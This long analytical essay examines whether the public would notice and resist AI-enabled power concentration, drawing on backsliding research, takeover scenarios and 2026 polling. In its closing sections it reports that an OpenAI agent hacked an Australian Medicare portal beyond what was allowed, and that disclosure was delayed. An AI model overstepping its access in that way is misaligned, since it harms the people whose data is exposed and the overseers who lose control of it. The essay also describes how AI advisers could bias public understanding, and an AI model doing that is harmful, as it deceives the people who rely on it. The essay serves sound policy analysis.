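Datasets covering many countries partly correct the bias toward famous cases. Friesen and Riedl coded 1,170 attacks on democracy in 14 countries. Governments carried out 71 percent of them in full, and opponents completely blocked or punished only 11 percent. About two-thirds of the attacks targeted the media, civic groups, civil liberties or opposition parties, and these often hit a particular person or organization. Attacks on courts, elections and other institutions were rarer and more severe, and the most severe tended to be laws.

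Friesen and Riedl report that widespread attacks on civil liberties were the most likely to provoke mass protest, although their detailed models cover resistance by judges and officials, not by crowds. If they are right, people protest most readily over losses they can feel, while many of the most damaging changes look like legal technicalities. This pattern would be expected if diffuse threats provoke weaker reactions. The dataset also records whether each attack hit a process, an organization or individuals, so researchers could use it to test directly whether having victims affects mobilization, but Friesen and Riedl don't report such a test.

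They did test which kinds of resistance worked, scoring each outcome from 0, for an attack the government carried out in full, to 1, for one that failed. Going from no resistance to the maximum raised the score by 0.52 when the resistance came from courts, 0.32 from officials, 0.17 from domestic civic groups and 0.09 from protesting citizens. Among the 114 most severe attacks, only courts and officials made a statistically clear difference.

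Courts and officials are also the first to stop resisting. Courts resisted 27 percent of attacks when the ruling party lacked a majority in parliament, but only 5 percent when it held two-thirds of the seats, while the frequency of protest hardly changed. Protest is the weaker check on average, but it is still available after a government has taken control of the courts and officials.

Just Security's *Big Tents and Collective Action Can Defeat Authoritarianism* summarizes research by Jonathan Pinckney and Claire Trilling on efforts to stop democratic backsliding. The probability of success was about 7.5 percent when opponents relied only on elections, lawsuits and legislatures, and 51.7 percent when a movement also used tactics such as protests, boycotts and strikes.

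The two studies measure different things. Friesen and Riedl score one attack at a time, so they count a march as a failure if it doesn't stop a law, even if it helps to win the next election. The comparison by Pinckney and Trilling may overstate the effect of movements, because large ones tend to form where the government is already unpopular and therefore easier to beat, with or without a movement. *Civil Society Resistance to Democratic Backsliding* (2025) similarly concludes that resistance works better once a leader has lost popular support, as Orbán had by 2026.

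In *Unity makes strength*, Panzano and Tomini (2026) compared 69 episodes of democratic backsliding that began between 2000 and 2023 to see which combinations of resistance were associated with a democracy's survival. No single form of resistance was present in every democracy that survived. The combinations most consistently associated with survival included resistance by courts or officials, non-violent protest, and either opposition parties or pressure from abroad. In Poland, judges, demonstrators and European Union institutions all resisted before the opposition won the election. Some democracies survived without such resistance. Panzano and Tomini counted a democracy as surviving if it had not broken down by 2023, so some of these successes may be temporary.

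Divisions among the powerful also played a part in several of the national episodes. Members of Yoon's party voted to impeach him, Netanyahu's defence minister spoke out, and a former loyalist defeated Orbán. Protest may encourage such splits, but a split also gives people reason to think protest could succeed, and it is unclear from these episodes which effect was larger.

Norad's *Pillars of protest* finds that mass movements are more likely to succeed when they grow out of established networks, and when they are large, non-violent and cut across social divisions. Such networks would help explain why Israelis could sustain a protest about judicial appointments for months. The finding also implies that people in a country with weak unions and civic groups might be unable to do so, even if they were equally worried.

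Georgia had large protests but lacked most of the other conditions. Brechenmacher and Joshi report that from 2023 tens of thousands of people rallied against a restrictive law on civic groups and later against the government's retreat from joining the European Union. The opposition parties never offered a united alternative. The government apparently manipulated the 2024 election, violently broke up demonstrations and passed laws that criminalized dissent. Georgians noticed the threat, judged it serious and acted together, but the government did not give way. According to Norad, campaigns for democracy have become more common in recent years, but their success rate has started to fall.

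## Would AI-enabled power concentration lack victims and a clear moment?

The argument about AI starts from the premise that AI could concentrate power in a few hands without visible victims or a clear moment of seizure. Nobody can check this against a past case, because no small group has yet used AI to take over a country. People who worry about the risk have written scenarios instead. A scenario can show that a path to concentrated power makes sense, but not how likely it is, and its author decides which events to leave out.

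The main scenarios differ in whether they would have victims and a clear moment. The table compares four of them. The speeds are rough because most authors give no timetable.

| Scenario | Who is visibly harmed? | Is there a date? | Is there a culprit? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden seizure with military AI | Ousted officials and anyone who resists | Yes, the day of the seizure | Yes, the new ruler | Hours or days, after longer preparation |
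| Democratic backsliding with AI's help | Opponents whom the government watches or prosecutes | Several small ones, and perhaps a large one at the end | Yes, the head of state | Months to years |
| Elections that lose their force | Few people at the end, when most are richer | No single one | Yes, but mostly out of sight | Years |
| Gradual disempowerment | People who lose their jobs, and later perhaps everyone | No single one | Nobody in particular | Years to decades |

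### A seizure that everyone can see

*AI-enabled coups* considers how a head of state, a military leader or the head of an AI company might take control of a country. Military AI that obeyed one person would remove the need to persuade soldiers. In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, combat robots surround the White House, and in another, a president imposes martial law and disbands the legislature. Anyone could date these events and name the person responsible, so the premise is false for the seizure itself, which would resemble Seoul in December 2024 more than the country of forty rules.

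The premise better fits the preparation for a seizure of power. A seizure would depend on groundwork actions, such as making military AI obey the president personally, and each could have a respectable reason. For example, a head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, and a tense rivalry with another country makes any delay look dangerous. In Clayton's experiment, many Americans saw a threat in a groundwork action, but only after someone had described it in plain words. The terms of a contract for military software might be secret, and few voters would read them even if they were public.

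A clear moment might also help less than it did in Seoul. *AI-enabled coups* notes that coups often succeed by creating the impression that they can't fail, and that AI could strengthen this impression. After a seizure of power, a conditional defender knows that everyone else is aware of it, but not whether they will resist. If the new ruler convinces her that the army and her neighbours have already given in, she will stay home.

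The same report describes a slower route, in which an elected leader uses AI to weaken the checks on the government. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use. Suppose a tax office can inspect one organization in a hundred each year. With cheap AI labour, it could inspect them all, find small errors in most of them, and prosecute only those that criticize the government. No law would have changed, so newspapers would have no new rule to report. There would still be victims, and Friesen and Riedl found that widespread attacks on civil liberties were the most likely to provoke mass protest. But campaigners would find it hard to prove that a series of ordinary-looking prosecutions had a political purpose.

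### Elections that continue but decide little

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote that report, later described a future that fits the premise more closely in the interview with Qureshi. In it, the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems run by big technology companies, and those systems favour candidates who suit the companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete on how much the state will give people. Voters choose the most generous one and are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy, directs investment and shapes what people believe.

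This future has no obvious victims and no single day on which democracy ends. Many people might not object to it even if somebody explained it to them. Like the voters in Luo and Przeworski's model, they could knowingly accept less control in exchange for something they want more.

But Hadshar is describing the end of the process. Before that, a country where most adults work would have to become one where nobody does. Unless that took generations, tens of millions of people would lose their jobs, and many would lose income before any handouts arrived. The early years probably wouldn't be quiet, though the later ones could be.

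80,000 Hours tells a similar story in more detail. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and its rival Paradox control of 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict disaster, and the proposal "dies quietly". By 2035 the economy has tripled, and the executives steer every major decision without ever having seized power.

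The story contains at least four events that newspapers would normally cover: the takeover of an industry, mass unemployment, a giant merger and a president who backs down. Most of them have a date and a named actor. They don't become trigger events because people want to beat China, and because people's AI advisers, which run on Apex's or Paradox's models, persuade them that the merger is good for the country. So the scenario depends more on AI influencing how people understand events than on a lack of events.

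### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which nobody has to want power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These systems also can't function without people, which forces whoever runs them to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of output.

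AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut a firm that doesn't, and a country that holds back risks falling behind its rivals. Each choice is sensible for whoever makes it, but together these choices remove the reasons anyone had to look after the public. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, made this case in an interview. Wiblin introduces the argument by saying that people could lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told".

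Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", mainly because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. For example, voters might ask the government to protect their jobs, but the companies that profit from automation would have more and more money to influence both the government and the voters.

Most of this answer is about stopping the process, and people could notice everything it describes. The paper says less about why they might fail to notice. One reason it gives is that nobody has ever seen a society that can manage without its people, so it's hard to appreciate how much a society's need for its people protects them. The paper also warns that some of the harms may be ones people can't recognize in advance.

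Prosperity can also make victims hard to see. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people live well but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose a woman's income doubles over twenty years while the economy grows tenfold. Her share of the economy has fallen to a fifth of what it was, but she notices that she can afford a better house. Public services might also improve, and crime might fall. In this scenario, the victims become visible only once their disempowerment is absolute, when they may have little influence left.

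Wages could similarly hide the change. A chart in the paper, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Suh, shows wages rising during the early years of automation and collapsing before it is complete. If that is right, workers would feel most secure shortly before they lost their bargaining power. The model is simplified, though, and if some jobs vanished long before others, some workers would be unhappy much sooner.

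### How AI could blur what people see

Hadshar and 80,000 Hours both worry that AI could make it harder for the public to understand what is happening. 80,000 Hours calls this "epistemic interference" and considers it the least studied of the routes to extreme power concentration. AI companies and governments might hide what their systems can do. Events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People might rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, either because someone trained them to or because nobody checked. People with better AI could also tailor persuasion campaigns to each legislator.

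Qureshi asked why people wouldn't just distrust what AI told them about the powerful. Hadshar replied that people could have dismissed everything on the internet too, but instead developed habits about which sites to trust. Hadshar also expects so much material to appear so quickly that nobody could keep up without AI to filter it. Blatant bias could therefore be safer than mild bias, because people might stop using AI systems that lied constantly but would have no reason to give up useful ones that were only slightly biased.

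This worry doesn't depend on the psychological findings that failed to replicate. A citizen who reasons perfectly will still reach the wrong conclusion if her sources leave out the facts that matter. She may never notice the change, or may notice it without judging it a threat.

AI could also make it harder for people to act together, even if everything it told them was true. Millions of South Koreans watched the same broadcast from the National Assembly and knew that others were watching. If each person instead gets a private summary of the news, she can't assume that her neighbours have heard about the merger or think it matters. Without that common knowledge, even well-informed people could stay at home.

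AI could equally help people notice. An AI system that had read all forty rules could have told the voter what the thirtieth one did and how it fitted with the rest. Hadshar thinks coordination tools might make the majority more powerful than ever, but warns that the same tools would help people planning a coup. 80,000 Hours concedes that AI may not become much more persuasive than people already are. A commenter on a reply to the gradual disempowerment paper says that even if 99 percent of AI-written material argued for handing power to AI, the other 1 percent could be just as engaging, because good writing would be so easy to produce.

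### Leverage that runs out

Even a public that acts together may fail once those in power no longer need it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours. Any of those people could refuse to work. Stead and Hobbs use the term "human redundancy" for a future in which automation undermines the value of people's labour, spending, military service and cooperation with the law. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put pressure on anyone.

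Psychological barriers matter more while the economy and the army still depend on people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a mass movement has a 60 percent chance of forming against a plain attempt to concentrate power, but only a 20 percent chance if the threat is diffuse. Suppose also that a movement has a 50 percent chance of success while the economy and the army depend on people, and a 5 percent chance once they don't. A diffuse threat then lowers the chance that a movement forms and succeeds from 30 percent to 10 percent in the first period, but from 3 percent to 1 percent in the second.

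| Stage | Chance of stopping a plain threat | Chance of stopping a diffuse threat | Cost of diffuseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, when a movement succeeds half the time | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Late, when a movement succeeds one time in twenty | 3% | 1% | 2 points |

Failing to mobilize early wastes a real opportunity to stop AI-enabled power concentration. Later, even a campaign that made everyone see the danger would raise the chance of stopping it by only 2 percentage points. But people have the least evidence of harm to point to in the early years, because most of them still have jobs and the worst harms are only forecasts.

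There might be no clear line between the two stages. Workers would probably lose leverage unevenly, with a strike by translators losing its force long before a strike by electricians. Citizens may also keep some influence that doesn't depend on their labour, such as votes that officials still count and courts that officials still obey. These could last a long time in a country with healthy institutions.

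States that live on oil revenue are the main real-world evidence that governments become less responsive when they need people less. *AI-enabled coups* and Kulveit and colleagues both point to them, because a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes tends to be less accountable to its citizens. The comparison may understate the risk, since oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and AI could free a government from its people far more completely. It may also overstate the risk, since many of these states were not democracies when the oil money arrived. Norway was, and it has remained one. The evidence therefore supports a link between need and responsiveness, but it doesn't show that an established democracy would collapse.

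### The case that people would have plenty to react to

Even slow paths to AI-enabled power concentration could produce victims, culprits and dates. Job losses may be the most important way this happens. When an office dismisses 2,000 people, it does so on a particular day, and each of them can tell a reporter what happened. Protests can also start without a named victim, as they did across Iran when its currency collapsed. If AI put a large part of the workforce out of work within a few years, people would hardly need to know constitutional law to see that something was wrong.

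The owners are also easier to name than the people who wrote the forty rules. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 percent of the AI chip market, by value, in the first quarter of 2026. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Their executives are public figures. An angry public would have a shorter list of people to blame than it does for climate change, although naming an owner doesn't show that the owner has done anything wrong.

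Governments will also have to make some of their decisions in public. In 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the company disabled them for every customer within hours. The order had a date, two named parties and many people who noticed that a product had stopped working, though it was not a power grab. Mergers, emergency laws and serious accidents involving AI could offer similar moments, and a sudden seizure of power has one by definition.

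This is a strong objection to the claim that nothing would ever set off a reaction, but a weaker one to the claim that the reaction might fail to protect people's influence, because an event can lead people to protest over a different grievance. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may demand an income, and the government may grant it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could make matters worse. If people live on payments funded by taxes on AI companies, they depend on the government for everything, while the government no longer needs their work. Protesters who won these payments would have given up much of their remaining leverage.

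Hungary is a more hopeful precedent, because anger about the economy and corruption seems to have ended sixteen years of democratic backsliding there. But this was possible only because changing the government also changed who controlled the rules. Replacing a president would do less if companies were making the important decisions.

### Whether there would be time to respond

Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, disputes that people would let gradual disempowerment happen. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from powerful AI. If everyone stood to lose everything, they would have an enormous incentive to prevent it. Davidson also finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose control against their will, since they could ask a truthful AI what was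 coming and are few enough to make a deal. Davidson estimates that a future in which AI reliably does what people intend and everybody still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

That reply offers the general public little reassurance. Davidson finds the argument much more convincing if most people lose their influence while those who own capital and control AI keep theirs. In that case, the people best placed to see the process and stop it would be the ones who gained from it.

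Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for the other side. In that case, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries make a deal difficult. Leaders don't expect to die, so they have less reason to take risks to prevent the loss. Most people prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them hard truths, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. Participants in Vu and colleagues' experiments behaved similarly when they chose not to find out what a child would receive. Davidson found the case more convincing than expected, but still thought such a large change unlikely.

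One co-author of the paper suggested in the comments that leaders might knowingly accept a future in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then takes over, or might fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating. Another asked why leaders would listen to truthful AI advisers, even if they could have them, given how often today's leaders appoint bad advisers. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a more sympathetic reply, argues mainly that competition rewards those who hand more control to AI at the expense of those who don't, so even people who notice the danger aren't free to stop.

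The two sides also disagree about history. A defender of the paper pointed to British tax officials, who still collect money in the king's name although the king now has little say in how it is spent. A critic replied that kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II lost his throne after trying to defy it, and Louis XVI of France was also executed.

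Such transfers of power often involve open conflict, as the critic says. But a king knew exactly which powers he had, and losing them did him great personal harm. Each citizen holds only a tiny share of political power, and so has an incentive to free-ride and leave its defence to others.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a different reason to expect time for a response. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organizations change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. AI may find new drugs much faster, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. Regulation, professional norms, organizational inertia and political opposition also slow change. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*,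 published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

They were not writing about coups, but their view implies that citizens would keep their leverage for longer. An army or a tax office that wanted to replace its staff with AI would have to rewrite its rules, buy and test new systems, and overcome resistance from people who didn't want to leave. If this took twenty years, citizens could object at several elections, and most could still withhold their work. 80,000 Hours fears that AI could advance so fast that elections come too rarely to matter, but that would be much less of a problem if replacing staff took this long.

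Slower change would also be harder to notice, since people may get used to each step before the next arrives. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to track the changes. Kapoor and colleagues don't assume this will happen by itself. They say institutions need serious reform, and that society's ability to withstand shocks from AI is the most neglected defence.

The slow institutions might also be the wrong ones to watch. An AI company can hand its research to its own systems without asking any outsider, while a hospital has to deal with regulators and doctors to change how it treats patients. Public life could therefore change gradually while a few organizations became far more capable than the rest. Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence against an early version of this. They gave AI agents open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan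 to repeat the test with newer models, so they may detect a change before it shows up elsewhere.

### Which links rest on evidence

The best-supported part of the argument is that, historically, people have had more influence when rulers needed them more. A few companies are also known to supply most of the chips and computing power behind advanced AI.

Forecasts about replacing people are weaker evidence. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. In the same survey, they gave the same odds of AI being able to automate all human occupations only by 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the researchers understood the question. AI has also advanced quickly since the survey.

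The remaining links come from reasoning about scenarios. Nobody has observed biased AI advisers keeping a whole country from recognizing a loss of power, or citizens trading their influence for generous payments from an automated economy. 80,000 Hours calls its economic routes to extreme power concentration "quite speculative". *AI-enabled coups* stated in April 2025 that all its main risk factors depended on AI far more capable than the systems of that time. Some of these factors would also require governments and armies to put such AI in charge of work that people do now.

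Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could replace some of this guesswork. Researchers could track AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws have become. They could also test whether votes and other democratic procedures still affect what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows at what point a loss of influence becomes critical.

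Researchers might also be able to put dates on a gradual process by turning such measurements into yes-or-no records, like the one of the freezing lake. For example, they could record each year whether a government raised more than half of its revenue from AI companies. In the 80,000 Hours story, the United States passes that mark by 2032, when the president can still propose to block a merger.

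## How the public has reacted to AI so far

No public has yet faced any of the scenarios for AI-enabled power concentration. But people have had several years to form opinions about AI, and in 2026 some Americans voted on AI data centers.

### How worried people are

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent US surveys that asked about AI in different ways. The wording affected the answers, but in all five surveys more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. In a Pew survey that offered a middle answer, for example, 52 percent were "more concerned than excited" about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer.

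More people agree when a question names a specific danger. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports that 73 percent of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Recent warnings about rogue AI agents may have raised the Quinnipiac figure. But the share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 percent, little changed from March.

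In the United States, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). American opinion doesn't represent global opinion, however. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, although worry was high in Western countries.

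### Whether people fear concentrated power

The questions that pollsters reported most prominently don't compare concern about a few companies or a government controlling AI with concern about jobs, children's safety, fraud or energy bills. The nearest evidence is indirect. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The first answer could include both a president with an army of robots and a terrorist using AI. In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, though people can distrust executives without expecting them to take over.

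About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC, the polling centre behind Labow's figures, that the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. This answer doesn't show how many of them oppose concentrated power or care which humans are in charge, because robots that obeyed one general perfectly would also be under human control.

### Top issues and major factors

Far fewer people put AI first when they have to choose. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3 percent of voters named AI data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, as the country's most important issue. After the midterm elections on November 3, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI came last, with 1 percent.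 Yet in exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called data centres a major factor.

These results are compatible, because a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue. The exit polls probably overstate how many people would have raised the subject themselves, since the question mentioned it. The low figures may understate concern. Reason argues that voters mainly fear data centres will raise electricity prices, so polls would record some of their anger as worry about the cost of living. Even Cygnal's 1 percent isn't an unprompted answer, because people chose from a list. An open question would better show what is on their minds.

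It is hard to show that AI changed anyone's vote. According to CBS News, most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counts 13 AI "boosters" among the 15 House Republicans who lost.

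But it was a bad year for Republicans, and their members of Congress tended to support data centres, so many of the losers would have been supporters of data centres even if voters had ignored the issue. Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. That could be because their opponents had also turned against data centres, or because the advertisements didn't work.

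### How near the harms seem

Few studies seem to have measured the psychological distance of AI risks directly. Some surveys cover one of the four kinds of distance, but none appears to cover all four for AI-enabled power concentration. The best evidence on social distance concerns work. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 27 percent of US workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. A much larger share of adults, about eight in ten, wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers from AI, so many people probably see the threat as falling mostly on others.

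According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), US adults in 2023 expected the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. AGI usually means AI that can do most of what a person can, so it is odd to expect it three years before human-level AI. Many respondents were probably guessing at what the terms meant. Still, they didn't think of advanced AI as generations away.

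*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that Swedes generally expected medical breakthroughs from AI within six to ten years, while many thought human-level AI was more than twenty years off. Only about a third expected AI to cause mass unemployment or seriously damage democracy. To the rest, the threat to democracy seemed distant more because they thought it unlikely than because they thought it far in the future.

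*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people what AI would do within ten years and how risky that would be. A positive score means that, on average, people expected the outcome or considered it risky, and a negative score means the opposite.

| Within ten years, AI… | Expected | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 |
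| determines warfare | 24 | 66 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 |
| makes political decisions | −17 | 63 |

People considered all five outcomes about equally risky but rated some much more likely than others. They expected surveillance but not political decisions by AI, though both are relevant to concentrated power. The survey predates the AI agents of 2026, so people may now think such decisions are more likely.

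Making a risk feel closer doesn't reliably change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI system about their own lives after a policy failure. In one experiment's story, cuts to science funding had left them waiting 14 months for a medical specialist. In the other's, a cyberattack had knocked out satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same subject, the exercise made both risks feel closer, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But it raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations and support for science funding by only 0.16.

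Neither experiment was about AI risk, but the exercise made the largest difference to people who knew little about the subject, so it might be useful for something as unfamiliar as AI-enabled power concentration. A government could also use it to make an invented threat feel close.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics worry that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could cause,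 how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. People in every group of that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, but that the two would be about equally serious if they happened.

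Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out people's other worries. They can't show what happens when a subject dominates the news for a year, or whether legislators with limited time drop one problem to work on another. The reverse could also happen, with worry about jobs and electricity bills crowding out concern about who controls AI. That possibility matters more for AI-enabled power concentration, and the experiments don't settle it.

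### Where people have acted

Street protests against AI itself appear to have stayed small. The caption of a photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a small group outside New York's City Hall before a hearing on AI safety. By comparison, the "No Kings" rallies that year drew millions.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40, according to Mills. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticized data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, though Reason, writing the day after the vote, counted two exceptions. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that four Ohio towns banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts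 of power, and five others, including Piqua and Urbana, banned all data centres.

Signing a petition takes little effort, but collecting enough signatures to put a measure on the ballot can take a good deal of organizing. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a proposed $6 billion data centre needed 1,122 signatures to challenge a zoning change, equal to 35 percent of the turnout in the last election for governor. They filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. If all the signatures were valid, that would equal nearly half of that turnout.

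Workers have been slower to act on their fears about AI. In the webinar Mills describes, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that young union members in Michigan were anxious about spending years learning a trade that AI might eliminate. Asked how politicians could respond, Mamo said there wasn't yet a robust set of answers. A worker who fears losing a job to AI in five years has no proposal to vote against, whereas the residents of Wilmington were responding to a zoning decision about four parcels of land.

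### Local harms or power itself

Most of the stated reasons for opposing data centres are concrete and local. Voters told reporters about electricity and water use, noise from cooling systems and the land the buildings take up. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting these projects for years. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that in a May Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 48 percent strongly opposed one.

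A data centre, like the waste incinerator in Klandermans's example, has an address, a developer to blame and a date on which the council will decide. Local people can also stop it without anyone else's help, so they have good reason to believe that acting together will work.

*Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) instead interprets the vote as a revolt against "tech oligarchs". Some evidence supports this. Mamo heard from voters who felt the world was slipping out of their control, though they weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. Some people in Cygnal's focus groups wondered whether data centres would expand surveillance. In Monterey Park, California, voters approved a ban in June although the developer had already withdrawn. A local campaigner made an argument about power, telling Governing, a magazine about state and local government, that future councils couldn't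 overturn the ban even if developers paid to elect friendly candidates.

Opposition also extends beyond people's own neighbourhoods. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres. But Ohio already has more than 200, and a new one anywhere in the state could affect everybody's electricity bill. The evidence fits a movement that formed around local problems and attracted some people with wider worries, but it doesn't show that those wider worries could have produced a movement on their own.

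The two grievances call for different remedies. A ban in Piqua protects Piqua's water but may send the data center to another town. If enough places refuse, computing power could grow more slowly for every company, but the firms that already own most of it would still own most of it. People worried about those firms' power would want remedies such as limits on mergers or on what governments may do with AI.

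The companies also have more at stake than any one voter, as Olson's argument would predict. Leading the Future, a political network supported by technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder, announced about $100 million in backing in 2025. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. Spending may influence voters less on a nearby building, about which many already have an opinion, than on a technical rule that few have heard of.

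### The Medicare breach as a possible trigger event

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI hacked a website that holds statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The government learned of the breach from OpenAI only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

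Officials then reacted quickly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the slow disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) also reports that the agent might have compromised three other government systems. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported on September 25 that new laws from 2027 might require AI companies to report such breaches.

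Four days later, The Queenslander published *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). On November 10, Albanese presented the findings of a review and announced a new AI safety regulator (The Queenslander, *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach*, 2026). According to Information Age, the government also planned "significant penalties".

The breach had a culprit and a date, but no individual patient seems to have become widely associated with it. There also appears to be no published poll of Australians' views before and after the breach, and no sign that it set off large protests. So it may have been a trigger event for the government but not for the public. That would fit Hadshar's suspicion that narrower groups are the more important check.

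The three months of silence are more worrying. A trigger event can mobilize people only once they know it has happened. Citizens in Seoul could film the soldiers themselves, but the first to know about an AI system's misbehaviour may be the company that runs it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays inside the government too.

The breach was also a failure to control an AI agent, not a grab for power. The obvious remedy, making agents follow their owners' instructions more closely, would make another hack less likely but would not limit an owner who wanted to misuse the agents.

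### Bills and the demand behind them

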